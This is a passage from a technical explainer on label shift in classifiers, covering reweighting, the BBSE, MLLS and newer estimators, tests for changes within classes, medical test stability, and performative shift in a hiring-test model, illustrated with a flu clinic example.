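Once the clinic has the weights, it can correct the classifier without retraining it. It multiplies each probability by the weight for that label and rescales:

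q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) / Σ_j w(j) p(j|x)

For a patient with fever and cough, the summer probabilities of 0.14 and 0.86 become 1.40 and 0.70 after multiplication, then 67% and 33% after rescaling. This method extends the odds rule to any number of classes. If the clinic only needs a yes or no, it can keep the summer model and get the same decisions by lowering the threshold for predicting flu from 50% to 7.5%.

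The alternative is to retrain on the summer data, with each example's loss multiplied by the weight of its label. Every flu patient then counts ten times and every other patient 0.82 times. Retraining needs the original data and more computation, and the clinic would have to repeat it whenever the rates changed. It makes the most sense for a model that doesn't produce usable probabilities, or for one too simple to fit the data well everywhere, because the weights then affect where it makes errors.

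For large neural networks, reweighting the outputs is usually the better choice. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) cites work by Byrd and Lipton on deep networks in which the effect of the weights fades as training continues. A plausible reason is that a network able to fit every training example has few errors left to trade off. But reweighting the outputs requires calibrated probabilities, even if the clinic estimated the weights with BBSE, which doesn't require them. Even with the correct weights, the model that gives patients with fever and cough a 30% chance of flu in summer would give them 84% in winter instead of 67%.

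BBSE can also produce negative weights when a class is rare in the target. Suppose the classifier flags 90 of 1,000 patients in a summer week. With a 10% false positive rate, it would flag about 100 even if nobody had flu, so the estimated flu rate is (0.09 − 0.10)/0.70, or −1.4%. At a true flu rate of 2%, the estimate would be negative in about one week in twelve.

In retraining, a negative weight is worse than a slightly wrong one because it reverses the sign of the loss. Training would then reward the model for getting flu patients wrong, and since many loss functions have no upper limit, it could keep lowering the weighted loss indefinitely. Lipton and colleagues therefore set negative weights to zero. They also skip the correction, by setting every weight to 1, if σ is too small to trust. MLLS avoids negative weights because it considers only rates between zero and one.

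Correct reweighting can still make a classifier worse by some measures. Zhang and colleagues found that when a few classes dominated the target data, reweighting raised accuracy slightly but considerably reduced macro-averaged recall (the share of each class that the classifier identifies, averaged over classes). With milder shifts, accuracy did not change significantly. They conclude that current methods for adapting classifiers are not consistently effective.

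Recall can fall even when the corrected probabilities are right. The most accurate classifier for the summer clinic never predicts flu and is right 98% of the time, but it misses every flu patient. If missing a case of flu does more harm than a false alarm, the clinic should still correct the probabilities, then choose a threshold that reflects those harms instead of using 50%.

### When the rates keep moving

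The flu rate keeps changing, rather than rising once from 2% to 20% and staying there. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies a model that has to distinguish flu from hay fever. The two have similar symptoms all year, but which is more common depends on the season and on outbreaks. Patients arrive one at a time, and the model must make a prediction for each but gets no feedback on whether it was right.

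BBSE can produce an estimate from a single patient. In the original clinic, a patient the classifier flags gives an estimated flu rate of (1 − 0.10)/0.70, or 129%, and a patient it does not flag gives (0 − 0.10)/0.70, or −14%. Neither rate is possible, but when 24% of patients are flagged, these estimates average exactly 20%. The single-patient estimate is therefore unbiased, and an algorithm can use it in place of the missing label.

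The simplest such algorithm in the paper, Follow The History, averages the estimates from all past patients. If the flu rate is 20% for half the year and 2% for the other half, this average will settle near 11%, which is wrong in both seasons. Averaging only recent patients follows the season better but is noisier. The standard error is 1.9 points with the last 1,000 patients and 6.1 with the last 100. Wu and colleagues tried windows of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cases and found that a fixed window was sometimes the best option, but its performance was inconsistent, particularly when its length matched the period of the shift.

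Their other main algorithm, online gradient descent, adjusts the weights slightly after each case in the direction that should reduce the classifier's expected error, without directly estimating the current rates. They prove that, as the number of cases grows, its average error approaches that of the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. The proof assumes that the expected error is a convex function of the weights, which they observed to be approximately true.

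Both algorithms were tested on simulated shifts in CIFAR-10 and on a collection of research papers whose mix of subjects changed over years of submissions. The second test is unusual in this literature because the shift was real. Both algorithms consistently matched or beat the best fixed weights, and gradient descent was the most accurate on average.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* that the best fixed weights are a low standard for a clinic whose flu rate changes tenfold, so they compare their algorithm with the best model for each moment. They also object to the convexity assumption, which is hard to justify when the error depends on which label has the highest probability.

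Bai and colleagues' method applies BBSE to a small batch of unlabelled cases in each round, uses the estimated rates to weight the model's losses on the labelled source data, and updates the model by gradient descent. Some estimated rates may be negative here too, but the method keeps the negative values because setting them to zero would bias the estimate. The loss in a single round may then not be convex, but the expected loss is, which is enough for their proof.

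The best step size for each update depends on how fast the label rates are changing, which is unknown in advance. The algorithm therefore runs several learners with different step sizes and combines them. Over T rounds, its total excess loss grows at most in proportion to V^(1/3) T^(2/3), where V is the total round-to-round change in the label rates. The average excess loss per round therefore approaches zero if V grows more slowly than T. No algorithm can achieve a better bound in general. A second version has a stronger guarantee if earlier data are informative about the present, as last winter's data would be for a flu clinic.

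### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly focused on improving estimates from small samples, especially when there are many classes. With 100 classes and 5,000 labelled validation images, each column of the confusion matrix is estimated from about 50 images, and inverting the matrix magnifies the resulting noise.

Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, addresses this by sharing information between similar classes. The method connects labels such as "car" and "bus" in a graph, based on the similarity of their names or images. It assumes that connected classes probably have similar target rates, and that the classifier's errors follow similar patterns for similar predicted labels. Because the method is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible rates for each class instead of a single number.

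On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the summed absolute error of the estimated rates was 0.22, compared with 0.71 for MLLS and 1.62 for BBSE. On CIFAR-10 the errors were 0.025, 0.052 and 0.112. The exact margins may not be reliable, because the table of results includes an error for EM on CIFAR-100 above the maximum possible distance between two sets of rates, and lists EM and MLLS as separate methods although EM is a way of computing MLLS. The similarity assumption could also be wrong in some applications. For example, flu and hay fever have similar symptoms, but their rates peak in different seasons.

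*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) introduces FMAPLS, another Bayesian method, which adds a Dirichlet prior to EM. The prior works much like adding imaginary cases of each class to the count. An earlier method, MAPLS, used the same number for every class, whereas FMAPLS adjusts the number for each class as it estimates the rates. The paper also presents an online version that updates the estimate after every case, without storing past data.

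They trained networks on imbalanced versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and tested them with different imbalances. The results below are for ImageNet with the most uneven target. The estimation error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect estimate.

| Method | Estimation error | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| MLLS | 1.584 | 46.0% |
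| BBSE | 0.351 | 50.9% |
| MAPLS | 0.229 | 51.2% |
| Online FMAPLS | 0.224 | 52.2% |
| FMAPLS | 0.180 | 52.8% |

MLLS did worst here, although it had clearly beaten BBSE in the experiments by Garg and colleagues. Poor calibration on classes with few training images could explain the reversal. More accurate rates did not always improve the predictions. In one CIFAR-100 test, FMAPLS had about half the estimation error of MLLS (0.053 against 0.109) but slightly lower accuracy (68.3% against 68.5%). On ImageNet, the online version needed about 10,000 cases to settle, and Hu and Barria show that making it respond faster makes it less accurate. That could be a serious limitation for a clinic that sees 1,000 patients in a season.

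Zhang and colleagues propose a simpler method, LEIP. It accepts the classifier's most confident predictions as correct and counts the labels among them. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, reweights each one using the current count, and adds the resulting label to the count. A final pass reweights every case with the completed count.

The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated weights, in thousandths, on CIFAR-10 under severe shift with 2,500 validation images. RLLS is a version of BBSE that pulls the weights towards 1 to reduce noise. Both calibration methods rescale the network's scores and add a correction for each class, but only vector scaling uses a separate scale for each class.

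| Calibration | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| Vector scaling | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Calibration made more difference than the choice between EM and LEIP. The confusion matrix method was the best of the three without calibration but by far the worst with vector scaling. All three did far better than counting the uncalibrated classifier's predicted labels with no correction, which gave an error of 50.1.

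LEIP also relies on the classes being easy to tell apart, as they mostly are in these image collections. In the flu clinic, the summer model never assigns anyone more than a 14% chance of flu, so all its confident predictions are "no flu". LEIP therefore starts with a flu rate of zero, and reweighting by zero can never raise it. LEIP would estimate a winter flu rate of 0%, while EM would find the correct 20% from the same probabilities.

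Other recent work is theoretical. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) studies how to estimate quantities beyond label rates in the target population, such as the model parameters that minimize a given loss there, as precisely as the data allow. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, studies how MLLS behaves when some target cases come from none of the known classes, as would happen if a few winter patients had a new disease.

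If such cases make up a share λ of the target, Lecestre proves they add at most a constant multiple of λ to the bound on the squared error of the estimated rates, whatever their features look like. This adds little to the bound while λ is small compared with k log(n/k)/n, where k is the number of classes and n is now the number of target cases. For two classes and 1,000 patients, that quantity is about 1.2%, or 12 patients. The guarantee therefore covers a few stray cases, but not a general change in flu patients' symptoms.

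## Testing whether the features within each class have changed

BBSE and MLLS will estimate a flu rate even if flu patients' symptoms have changed, but the estimate will then usually be wrong. Collecting data from more patients without confirmed diagnoses will only make it more precise. The clinic can use such data to partly check whether P(x|y) has changed, but a few hundred confirmed diagnoses allow a much better check.

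### A new flu rate or new symptoms?

The best-known tests for "label shift" check whether P(y) has changed and assume that P(x|y) has not. They are easy to confuse with tests of whether P(x|y) has changed.

Lipton and colleagues test whether P(y) has changed by comparing the classifier's outputs on source and target data, using a standard test for whether two samples have the same distribution. If P(x|y) is stable and the confusion matrix is invertible, the outputs have the same distribution exactly when the label rates are equal. When they removed half the images of one digit from the MNIST source data, their test detected the change more reliably than a kernel test on the images.

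Unless P(x|y) is stable, a positive result shows only that P(x) has changed. Suppose the share of patients with fever and cough rises from 11.4% to 24%. Flu may have risen from 2% to 20% of patients, or it may still be at 2% while a cold virus has raised the share of other patients with these symptoms from 10% to 23%. The test result would be the same in both cases.

*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* describes a method that updates a running score after each patient. For a clinic watching for a rise from 2% to 20%, a patient with fever and cough would multiply the score by 2.1, and any other patient would multiply it by 0.86. The score restarts from 1 whenever it falls below 1, and an alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold.

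In simulations with a threshold that gave a false alarm about every 500 cases, the method took 29 cases on average to detect a rise in the positive rate from 40% to 70%. When the classes also moved closer together, it took 70. When the negatives came to have higher feature values than the positives, it took 541, longer than the average wait for a false alarm with no change. A more general test for changes in the classifier's outputs took 177.

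### Looking for a mixture that fits

Under label shift, the distribution of the target features must be a mixture of the source's class-conditional distributions. The clinic can estimate these distributions from its summer patients, then check whether a mixture at any flu rate fits the winter patients' features. A single yes-or-no feature is almost useless here, because any flag rate between 10% and 80% fits some flu rate. The check needs more possible feature values than there are classes.

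Suppose the classifier sorts patients into three risk groups, and medium or high risk corresponds to fever with cough. As in the earlier vaccination example, the vaccine reduces the flu rate to 10% and makes the remaining cases milder.

| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu patients before vaccination | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Flu patients after vaccination | 50% | 40% | 10% |
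| Other patients, both times | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Expected per 1,000 patients after vaccination | 860 | 112 | 28 |
| Closest mixture of the old distributions | 880 | 86 | 34 |

Even the closest mixture, which has a flu rate of 2.9%, predicts too few medium-risk patients and too many high-risk ones. If the clinic knew the old distributions exactly, a chi-squared test at the 5% level would detect the mismatch in about 85% of samples of 1,000 patients.

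Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, developed a test of this kind for a continuous score, such as a classifier's predicted probability. They assume only that the score has the same distribution within each class, which is weaker than label shift but sufficient for estimating the new rate from the score. The test works as follows:

1. Calculate the cumulative distribution of the score among source positives, source negatives and unlabelled target cases.
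2. Find the mixture of the two source distributions that is closest to the target distribution. The remaining distance, T, is the test statistic.
3. Estimate the target's positive rate, and smooth the source scores to get a density for each class.
4. Use these densities and the estimated rate to simulate many datasets of the original size in which the assumption is true.
5. Calculate T for each simulated dataset. The p-value is the share of them in which T is at least as large as in the real data.

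The simulation is necessary because T is above zero by chance even when the assumption holds.

In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues suggest a check that can use many features at once:

1. Estimate the importance weights with BBSE, and weight each labelled source case by the weight for its label.
2. Choose a numerical summary of the features and a kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two cases are.
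3. Add the average similarity among the weighted source cases to the average similarity among the target cases, then subtract twice the average similarity between the two groups.

The result is a squared distance between the weighted source and the target. Under label shift, it should be about as small as sampling error and error in the weights would allow. Lipton and colleagues don't give a cut-off, but a simulation like that of Vaz and colleagues could supply one. The summary must contain more than the predicted class, because BBSE sets its weights to match the shares of predicted classes. A check on those shares alone would always give zero unless BBSE had clipped a negative weight.

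### Why passing proves little

A good fit is only weak evidence for label shift, though a poor fit is evidence against it. Vaz and colleagues give a counterexample in which the target positives are unchanged but the target negatives now look exactly like positives. A mixture of 100% positives then fits perfectly.

One of their simulations includes this case. Source scores are centred on 0 for negatives and 2 for positives. In the target, 60% of cases are positive, and the researchers vary the centre of the negatives. The test usually rejects the assumption when the target distribution is visibly different from any mixture of the two source classes, but its power drops again when the target negatives are also centred on 2. The estimated positive rate would then be about 100%, although the true rate is 60%. In the clinic, this could happen if all the patients without flu had a virus with the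 same symptoms.

The bank that charges risky borrowers more is an even harder case. The applications don't change, so a mixture with the old default rate fits them perfectly, and neither check can detect the change in P(x|y).

### The same evidence under two assumptions

What a change in the data means depends on what the analyst assumes has stayed fixed. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) makes this explicit with a test that works like a betting game. An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and repeatedly bets against a null hypothesis, such as "the new model is no more accurate than the old one". If the null is true, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. This lets a researcher check the bettor's wealth after every batch and reject the null as soon as it reaches $20.

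In each round, the researcher trains a model on a small labelled batch and applies it to unlabelled cases, then repeats this with batches simulated under the null hypothesis. The bettor gains money if the model predicts more positives in the real data than in the simulated data.

A gain in the bettor's wealth shows only that the joint distribution of x and y differs from the null. The change must be in P(y) if P(x|y) is fixed, and in P(y|x) if P(x) is fixed. The wealth is calculated the same way under either assumption, so it cannot show which one is right.

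Tenzer and colleagues illustrate both cases by comparing two language models on mathematics questions. In one experiment, y is whether a model's answer is right, and x is whether that answer matches the answer of a third model, which acts as the judge. Label shift here assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both models' answers.

Suppose the judge approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and its overall approval rate is 60% for the old model and 65% for the new one. If the first two rates are the same for both models, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 68.8%. But accuracy could also have stayed at 62.5% if the judge approved 23% of the new model's wrong answers instead of 10%. This is plausible in the experiment because the judge and the new model both came from the Qwen2.5 family and might make some of the same mistakes.

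In another experiment, x indicates which of two sets a question came from. The researchers choose the mix of questions, so they can keep P(x) fixed. A gain then means the new model is better on at least one set.

### Checking with confirmed diagnoses

Labelled target cases can largely show whether the features within each class have changed. Under label shift, a fixed classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity (the share of negatives it correctly identifies) in the source and the target. Its AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, also stays the same, because it depends only on the distributions within each class.

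Other common measures can change while P(x|y) stays the same. From summer to winter, the accuracy of the fever-and-cough rule falls from 89.8% to 88%, while the share of flagged patients who have flu rises with the flu rate.

The comparison should use the original classifier with its original threshold, because lowering the threshold to suit the winter flu rate would itself change the sensitivity. With two classes, reweighting the probabilities does not change the AUC, because it multiplies everyone's odds by the same number and so preserves their order.

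Even an improvement in these measures can be a sign of trouble. In the bank example, predicting default for borrowers with high debt has a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 73% before the bank changes its interest rates, and 72% and 76% afterwards. The AUC rises from 0.68 to 0.74. The measures improve because the new rates make some of the predictions come true, not because the model has become better at finding risky borrowers.

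All three measures can also stay the same while the features change without affecting the classifier's output. The clinic can check for this by comparing summer flu patients with winter flu patients, one symptom at a time, then doing the same for patients without flu. With images, it could train a second classifier to distinguish source from target cases that have the same label. If that classifier does better than chance on new cases, P(x|y) has changed. But the change may not affect the estimated flu rate if the original classifier's scores still have the same distribution within each class.

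The number of diagnoses needed depends on how large a change the clinic wants to detect. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of flu patients in each season is roughly

n = 7.85 × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

where s₁ and s₂ are the sensitivities in the two seasons. Detecting a fall from 80% to 50% takes about 36 flu patients per season. A fall to 70% takes about 290, and a fall to 75% about 1,090. To find 290 flu patients by testing people at random, the clinic would have to test about 1,450 in winter and 14,500 in summer. It could save effort by using patients it already knows to have flu, provided that their symptoms did not affect who got a diagnosis. If only flagged patients get a laboratory test, for example, the measured sensitivity will be 100%.

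Finding no difference in a small sample is only weak evidence that there is none. If the classifier flags 40 of 50 winter flu patients, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 67–89%. With a true flu rate of 20% and no change in specificity, sensitivities in this range would give BBSE estimates from 16% to 23%.

Errors in specificity matter more when flu is rare. If specificity fell from 90% to 85% while 2% of patients had flu, BBSE would estimate that 9% had it.

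A random sample of diagnoses also gives a direct estimate of the flu rate. With 100 winter patients, this estimate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If it differs from the BBSE estimate by more than sampling error can explain, the clinic should reject label shift. If the two agree, Vaz and colleagues suggest averaging them, giving more weight to the more precise estimate. The BBSE estimate's standard error was 3.4 points, so the weighted average has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

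### How stable are medical tests?

Many medical studies compare sensitivity and specificity at different disease rates, mostly without feedback from a predictive model. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* repeats the usual advice to treat the two measures as "inherently stable", but acknowledges that study design and population can indirectly make them vary with prevalence.

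The evidence suggests that a test's sensitivity and specificity often vary with prevalence. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests from 552 meta-analyses. It excluded case–control studies, in which researchers choose the ratio of sick to healthy people. Within each meta-analysis, it divided the studies into quarters by prevalence, then adjusted for the type of disease and test, the clinical setting and the risk of bias.

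| Prevalence | Odds ratio for sensitivity | Odds ratio for specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1 | 1 |
| Second quarter | 1.17 | 0.74 |
| Third quarter | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Highest quarter | 1.47 | 0.47 |

For a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the lowest quarter, these ratios imply about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity in the highest. The false positive rate would almost double, from 10% to 19%. If 20% of patients in the highest quarter had the disease, BBSE using the lowest quarter's sensitivity and specificity would estimate 32%.

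*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes an earlier, smaller review with more mixed results. The review found a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of 23 meta-analyses. Specificity fell by 0.1–0.5 percentage points for each additional percentage point of prevalence.

Prevalence itself may not cause these differences. Murad and colleagues suggest that it often stands in for the severity of disease. For instance, specialist clinics may see more people with a disease, and sicker ones, whose disease is easier to detect. Imperfect reference tests could also contribute. The studies were done in different places, so comparing them does not show that a test's sensitivity would change this much between seasons in one clinic.

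A different explanation applies to diseases that doctors define by a cut-off on a continuous measurement, such as blood glucose. Suppose the true value is normally distributed, the cut-off is one standard deviation above the mean, and a test measures the value with a random error of half a standard deviation. Then 16% of people have the disease, and the test has a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 93%. If everyone's true value rises by one standard deviation, 50% have the disease. Sensitivity rises to 85%, because people with the disease are now further above the cut-off on average, and specificity falls to 85%, because a larger share of healthy people are just below it. The test's measurement error is the same as before, but P(x|y) has changed in the direction that Murad and colleagues found.

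Some tests come close to meeting the assumption. *Accuracy of Xpert Clostridium difficile assay for the diagnosis of Clostridium difficile* pools studies of a test for a bacterial infection of the gut. In studies where fewer than 15% of samples were positive, sensitivity was 99%, specificity 96% and AUC 0.99. Where more were positive, the figures were 97%, 95% and 0.98. Results still varied considerably among the studies within each group, so similar averages don't guarantee that the test will perform the same way in every hospital.

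### When the mix within a class changes

*The spectrum effect* describes an exercise test for coronary artery disease in which a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in patients with systolic blood pressure of 100–140, but by 3.8 in those with higher pressure. A change in the mix of patients could therefore change the test's overall performance even if the disease rate stayed the same.

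Age can have the same effect in the flu clinic. Suppose 90% of flu patients under 65 have fever with cough, but only 50% of older flu patients do. Among patients without flu, 10% have these symptoms, regardless of age. In the second winter, a new strain mainly affects older people.

| Per 1,000 patients | First winter | Second winter |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 with flu | 150 | 100 |
| 65 or over with flu | 50 | 100 |
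| Under 65 without flu | 550 | 600 |
| 65 or over without flu | 250 | 200 |
| All with fever and cough | 240 | 220 |

The flu rate is 20% in both winters, and the clinic's overall age mix is the same. But the share of flu patients with fever and cough falls from 80% to 70% in the second winter, because more of them are older. BBSE would wrongly estimate that the flu rate fell to 17%.

If the clinic records age, it can still estimate the flu rate separately for each age group, as it could after the vaccination drive aimed at older people. In the second winter, 150 of the 700 younger patients have fever and cough, which implies a flu rate of 14%. Among the 300 older patients, 70 have the symptoms, which implies 33%. Together these give 200 flu patients out of 1,000, which is the correct rate of 20%.

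### Letting a few features change with the label

This calculation assumes sparse joint shift, as defined in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022). The label and a small set of features can change together in any way, but the distribution of the remaining features, given the label and that set, must stay the same. In the clinic, the set contains only age. If the set is empty, sparse joint shift is the same as label shift.

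The analyst may not need to know which features have changed. The paper's method, SEES, looks for weights that make the labelled source data resemble the unlabelled target data. Unlike BBSE's weights, these can depend on a few features as well as the label. One version, SEES-d, tries different sets of discrete features and keeps the set that fits best. Another, SEES-c, handles continuous features and penalizes weights that depend on many of them.

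The answer is unique only if the features that did not change still distinguish the labels after accounting for those that did. This generally requires several features. If the clinic recorded only age and fever with cough, it might not be able to tell from the unlabelled data which of them had changed along with flu, so it would have to assume that it was age.

Chen and colleagues tested SEES-d on COVID-19 data in which they simulated a variant that was more harmful to older people. In the source, 40% of each age group tested positive, compared with 80% of older people and 50% of younger people in the target. SEES-d correctly identified age as the feature that had changed. It estimated a 16.7 percentage point difference in the classifier's accuracy between source and target, close to the true 15.5. BBSE estimated 26.3, and KLIEP, a method that assumes covariate shift, estimated 1.6.

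They also tested the methods on real differences between places and years. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, in estimating how much a model's accuracy had changed.

| Dataset | Source and target | SEES-c | SEES-d | BBSE | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Different states | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | Different states | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance | Different years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

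The paper reports that SEES-c reduced the error by up to 66% compared with KLIEP. Compared with BBSE, the reduction was 19–44%. SEES-d did slightly worse than BBSE on the insurance data, so label shift may have been a reasonable approximation there. Tenzer and colleagues also examined health insurance, using Californian census data, and concluded that P(x|y) was stable between 2017 and 2019.

When Chen and colleagues simulated pure label shift, the extra flexibility made both versions of SEES do slightly worse than BBSE, and their errors often grew as more features changed together with the label.

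Assuming sparse joint shift does not help the bank either, because the original joint distribution of applications and defaults still fits the new applications perfectly. The bank needs repayment records to learn that more borrowers are defaulting.

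## When the model changes label rates but not the features within each class

The vaccination forecast in the six-case table changed P(y) but not P(x|y), because it affected infections before any symptoms arose. A hiring test can do the same. Economists analysed such a test decades before machine learning researchers began studying performative prediction.

### Hiring by test score

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, describe a labour market in which workers first decide whether to acquire a skill, at a cost that varies from person to person. An employer then sees each worker's test score, but not whether they have the skill, and gives the job to anyone scoring above a threshold, θ. The skill is the label, y, and the score is the feature, x. The distribution of scores depends only on whether the worker has the skill.

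Workers know the threshold when they decide. Acquiring the skill makes sense if it raises their chance of getting the job by enough, multiplied by the wage, to cover its cost. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, with a density of 2x among skilled workers and 2(1 − x) among unskilled ones. The chances of scoring above θ are then

P(x > θ | skilled) = 1 − θ²

P(x > θ | unskilled) = (1 − θ)²

The difference between them is 2θ(1 − θ). If the wage is 1 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of workers whose cost is below this difference is also 2θ(1 − θ). This is the skilled share, π(θ).

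| Threshold, θ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled workers who get the job | 96% | 75% | 36% |
| Unskilled workers who get the job | 64% | 25% | 4% |
| Share of workers who acquire the skill | 32% | 50% | 32% |
| Share of all workers who get the job | 74.24% | 50% | 14.24% |
| Chance that a worker who scores 0.8 is skilled | 65% | 80% | 65% |

An employer who raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 to get better workers ends up with fewer skilled applicants, because most people who acquire the skill now fail the test. A very low threshold also discourages training, because unskilled workers will probably get the job anyway. Coate and Loury prove that, under fairly general conditions, the skilled share rises to a single peak and then falls as the threshold increases, and that it is zero when everyone passes or nobody does.

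The employer's own rule caused the fall from 50% to 32%, yet it is label shift in the strict sense. Skilled workers' scores have the same distribution as before, and so do unskilled workers' scores. If the employer has test results from earlier workers whose skill it knows, it can calculate that 36% of the skilled ones and 4% of the unskilled ones scored above 0.8. BBSE then recovers the new skilled share from the 14.24% of applicants who pass:

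π = (0.1424 − 0.04)/(0.36 − 0.04) = 0.32

The employer could also use the share of applicants who pass the old threshold of 0.5, which is 41%. The estimate is then (0.41 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25), or 32% again. With 1,000 applicants and known pass rates for each class, its standard error is 3.1 percentage points instead of 3.5.

Neither calculation uses the wage, the costs or the formula for π(θ). BBSE would still work if workers were misinformed about the threshold or acquired the skill for reasons unrelated to the job, as long as scores depended only on skill. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a lender can see new applicants' features after deploying a model, but can't easily see whether their risk of default has changed. An employer in the Coate–Loury market can't see skill directly either, but can infer how common it is from the scores.

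Coate and Loury developed the model to study discrimination. Suppose two groups of workers have the same training costs and the same score distribution within each skill class, but employers believe that nobody in one group has the skill. Employers will hire nobody from that group, so nobody in it will pay for training, and the belief will be correct. Less extreme beliefs can also confirm themselves under other assumptions about costs and scores. The groups then differ in P(y) but not in P(x|y), which is a label shift. An employer who adjusted for it would predict each worker's skill correctly, but would be wrong to conclude that one group was inherently less capable.

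No single employer can end this situation in the model, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet. π changes with the threshold they expect across the market. Similarly, the model of a company that supplies predictions to a small part of a market may have little effect on the label rates, while many companies using similar models could have a large effect.

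### Predicting the response to a new threshold

Somerstep, Sun and Ritov (2024), in *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets*, generalize the hiring example. In most research on strategic behaviour, people change their features, and in some versions the new features then cause a new label. Somerstep and colleagues reverse this order:

1. A person sees the deployed model and chooses a new label, weighing its benefits against the cost of changing.
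2. Nature then draws the person's features from the original distribution for that label, Φ(x|y).

People cannot change x directly, so the distribution map is D(θ) = P_θ(y) Φ(x|y). Only P_θ(y) depends on the model, so any change the model causes in the distribution is label shift.

Their other example is less convincing as a case of stable P(x|y). Creators on a social media platform choose what kind of content to make, and a recommendation system receives noisy measurements of it, such as likes, views and the sentiment of comments. But the number of views depends on how often the system recommends the content, and the comments depend on who sees it. A new system could therefore change the measurements even if the content stayed the same.

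An employer can use BBSE to estimate how a new threshold has changed the workforce, but choosing a good threshold requires predicting that change. Suppose a skilled hire is worth 2 and an unskilled hire loses 1. An employer who keeps resetting the threshold to suit the current workforce would settle at about 0.37, with 46% of workers skilled. One who anticipated the workers' response would choose 0.45, which raises the skilled share to nearly 50% and the employer's average payoff per applicant from 0.59 to 0.64. However, workers' average wages minus training costs would fall from 0.51 to 0.42, because the higher threshold excludes more of them.

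Somerstep and colleagues found a similar conflict. They prove that, under certain conditions, employers in the Coate–Loury market get a higher payoff and a more skilled workforce when they anticipate how workers will respond. In simulations of more complicated markets, employers still benefited and workers usually became more skilled, but workers' overall welfare fell.

In practice the employer wouldn't know the distribution of training costs. Bracale and colleagues estimate it from how workers respond to several thresholds:

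1. For each threshold, calculate how much the skill increases a worker's expected wage. Past data on scores and skill are enough for this.
2. Deploy each threshold and estimate the resulting skilled share, either by observing workers' choices or with the method of Lipton and colleagues.
3. Fit a curve that gives the skilled share as a function of the wage benefit, and that never falls as the benefit rises. Give more weight to estimates from larger samples.
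4. For any new threshold, calculate the benefit and read the predicted skilled share from the curve.

The curve estimates the share of workers whose training costs are below a given amount, so it never falls as that amount increases. The employer can use this to bound the skilled share at thresholds it hasn't tried, even though that share rises and then falls as θ increases. For example, if the employer has tried thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, it has observed the skilled share at benefits of 0.50 and 0.32. At a threshold of 0.6 the benefit would be 0.48, which is between those two, so the skilled share must be between 32% and 50%, and the true figure is 48%. At 0.2 the benefit would be 0.32, the same as at 0.8, so the employer can predict a skilled share of 32% without trying that threshold.

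Assuming so little about the shape of the curve makes learning slow. In the standard case, the error of a simple monotone fit shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. Bracale and colleagues prove a rate of this kind for workers whose choices the employer can observe. They give a simulation but no proof for choices inferred from test scores.

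They also propose a way to learn while still making reasonable decisions. The employer alternates between trying new thresholds and using the best one found so far, in episodes that double in length. With the simple monotone fit, the total excess loss over M deployments grows roughly as M^(3/4), however many parameters the model has. The bound for a more general method, which does not assume the reverse causal structure, gets worse as the number of parameters rises.

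### Do people respond only to the wage benefit?

Some evidence suggests that real people would not follow the curve exactly. Coate and Loury showed that if affirmative action requires employers to hire equal shares of two groups, employers may lower the threshold for the group they think is less skilled. That can reduce the group's incentive to train, as in the column for 0.2 above, and so confirm the employers' low opinion, a result Coate and Loury call a patronizing equilibrium. *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) tested the theory in an experiment. The outcome in which affirmative action works was easy to reproduce. But in the conditions that should have led to a patronizing equilibrium, subjects invested more than the theory predicted. The researchers attribute this to a certainty effect, the tendency to give extra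 weight to certain outcomes.

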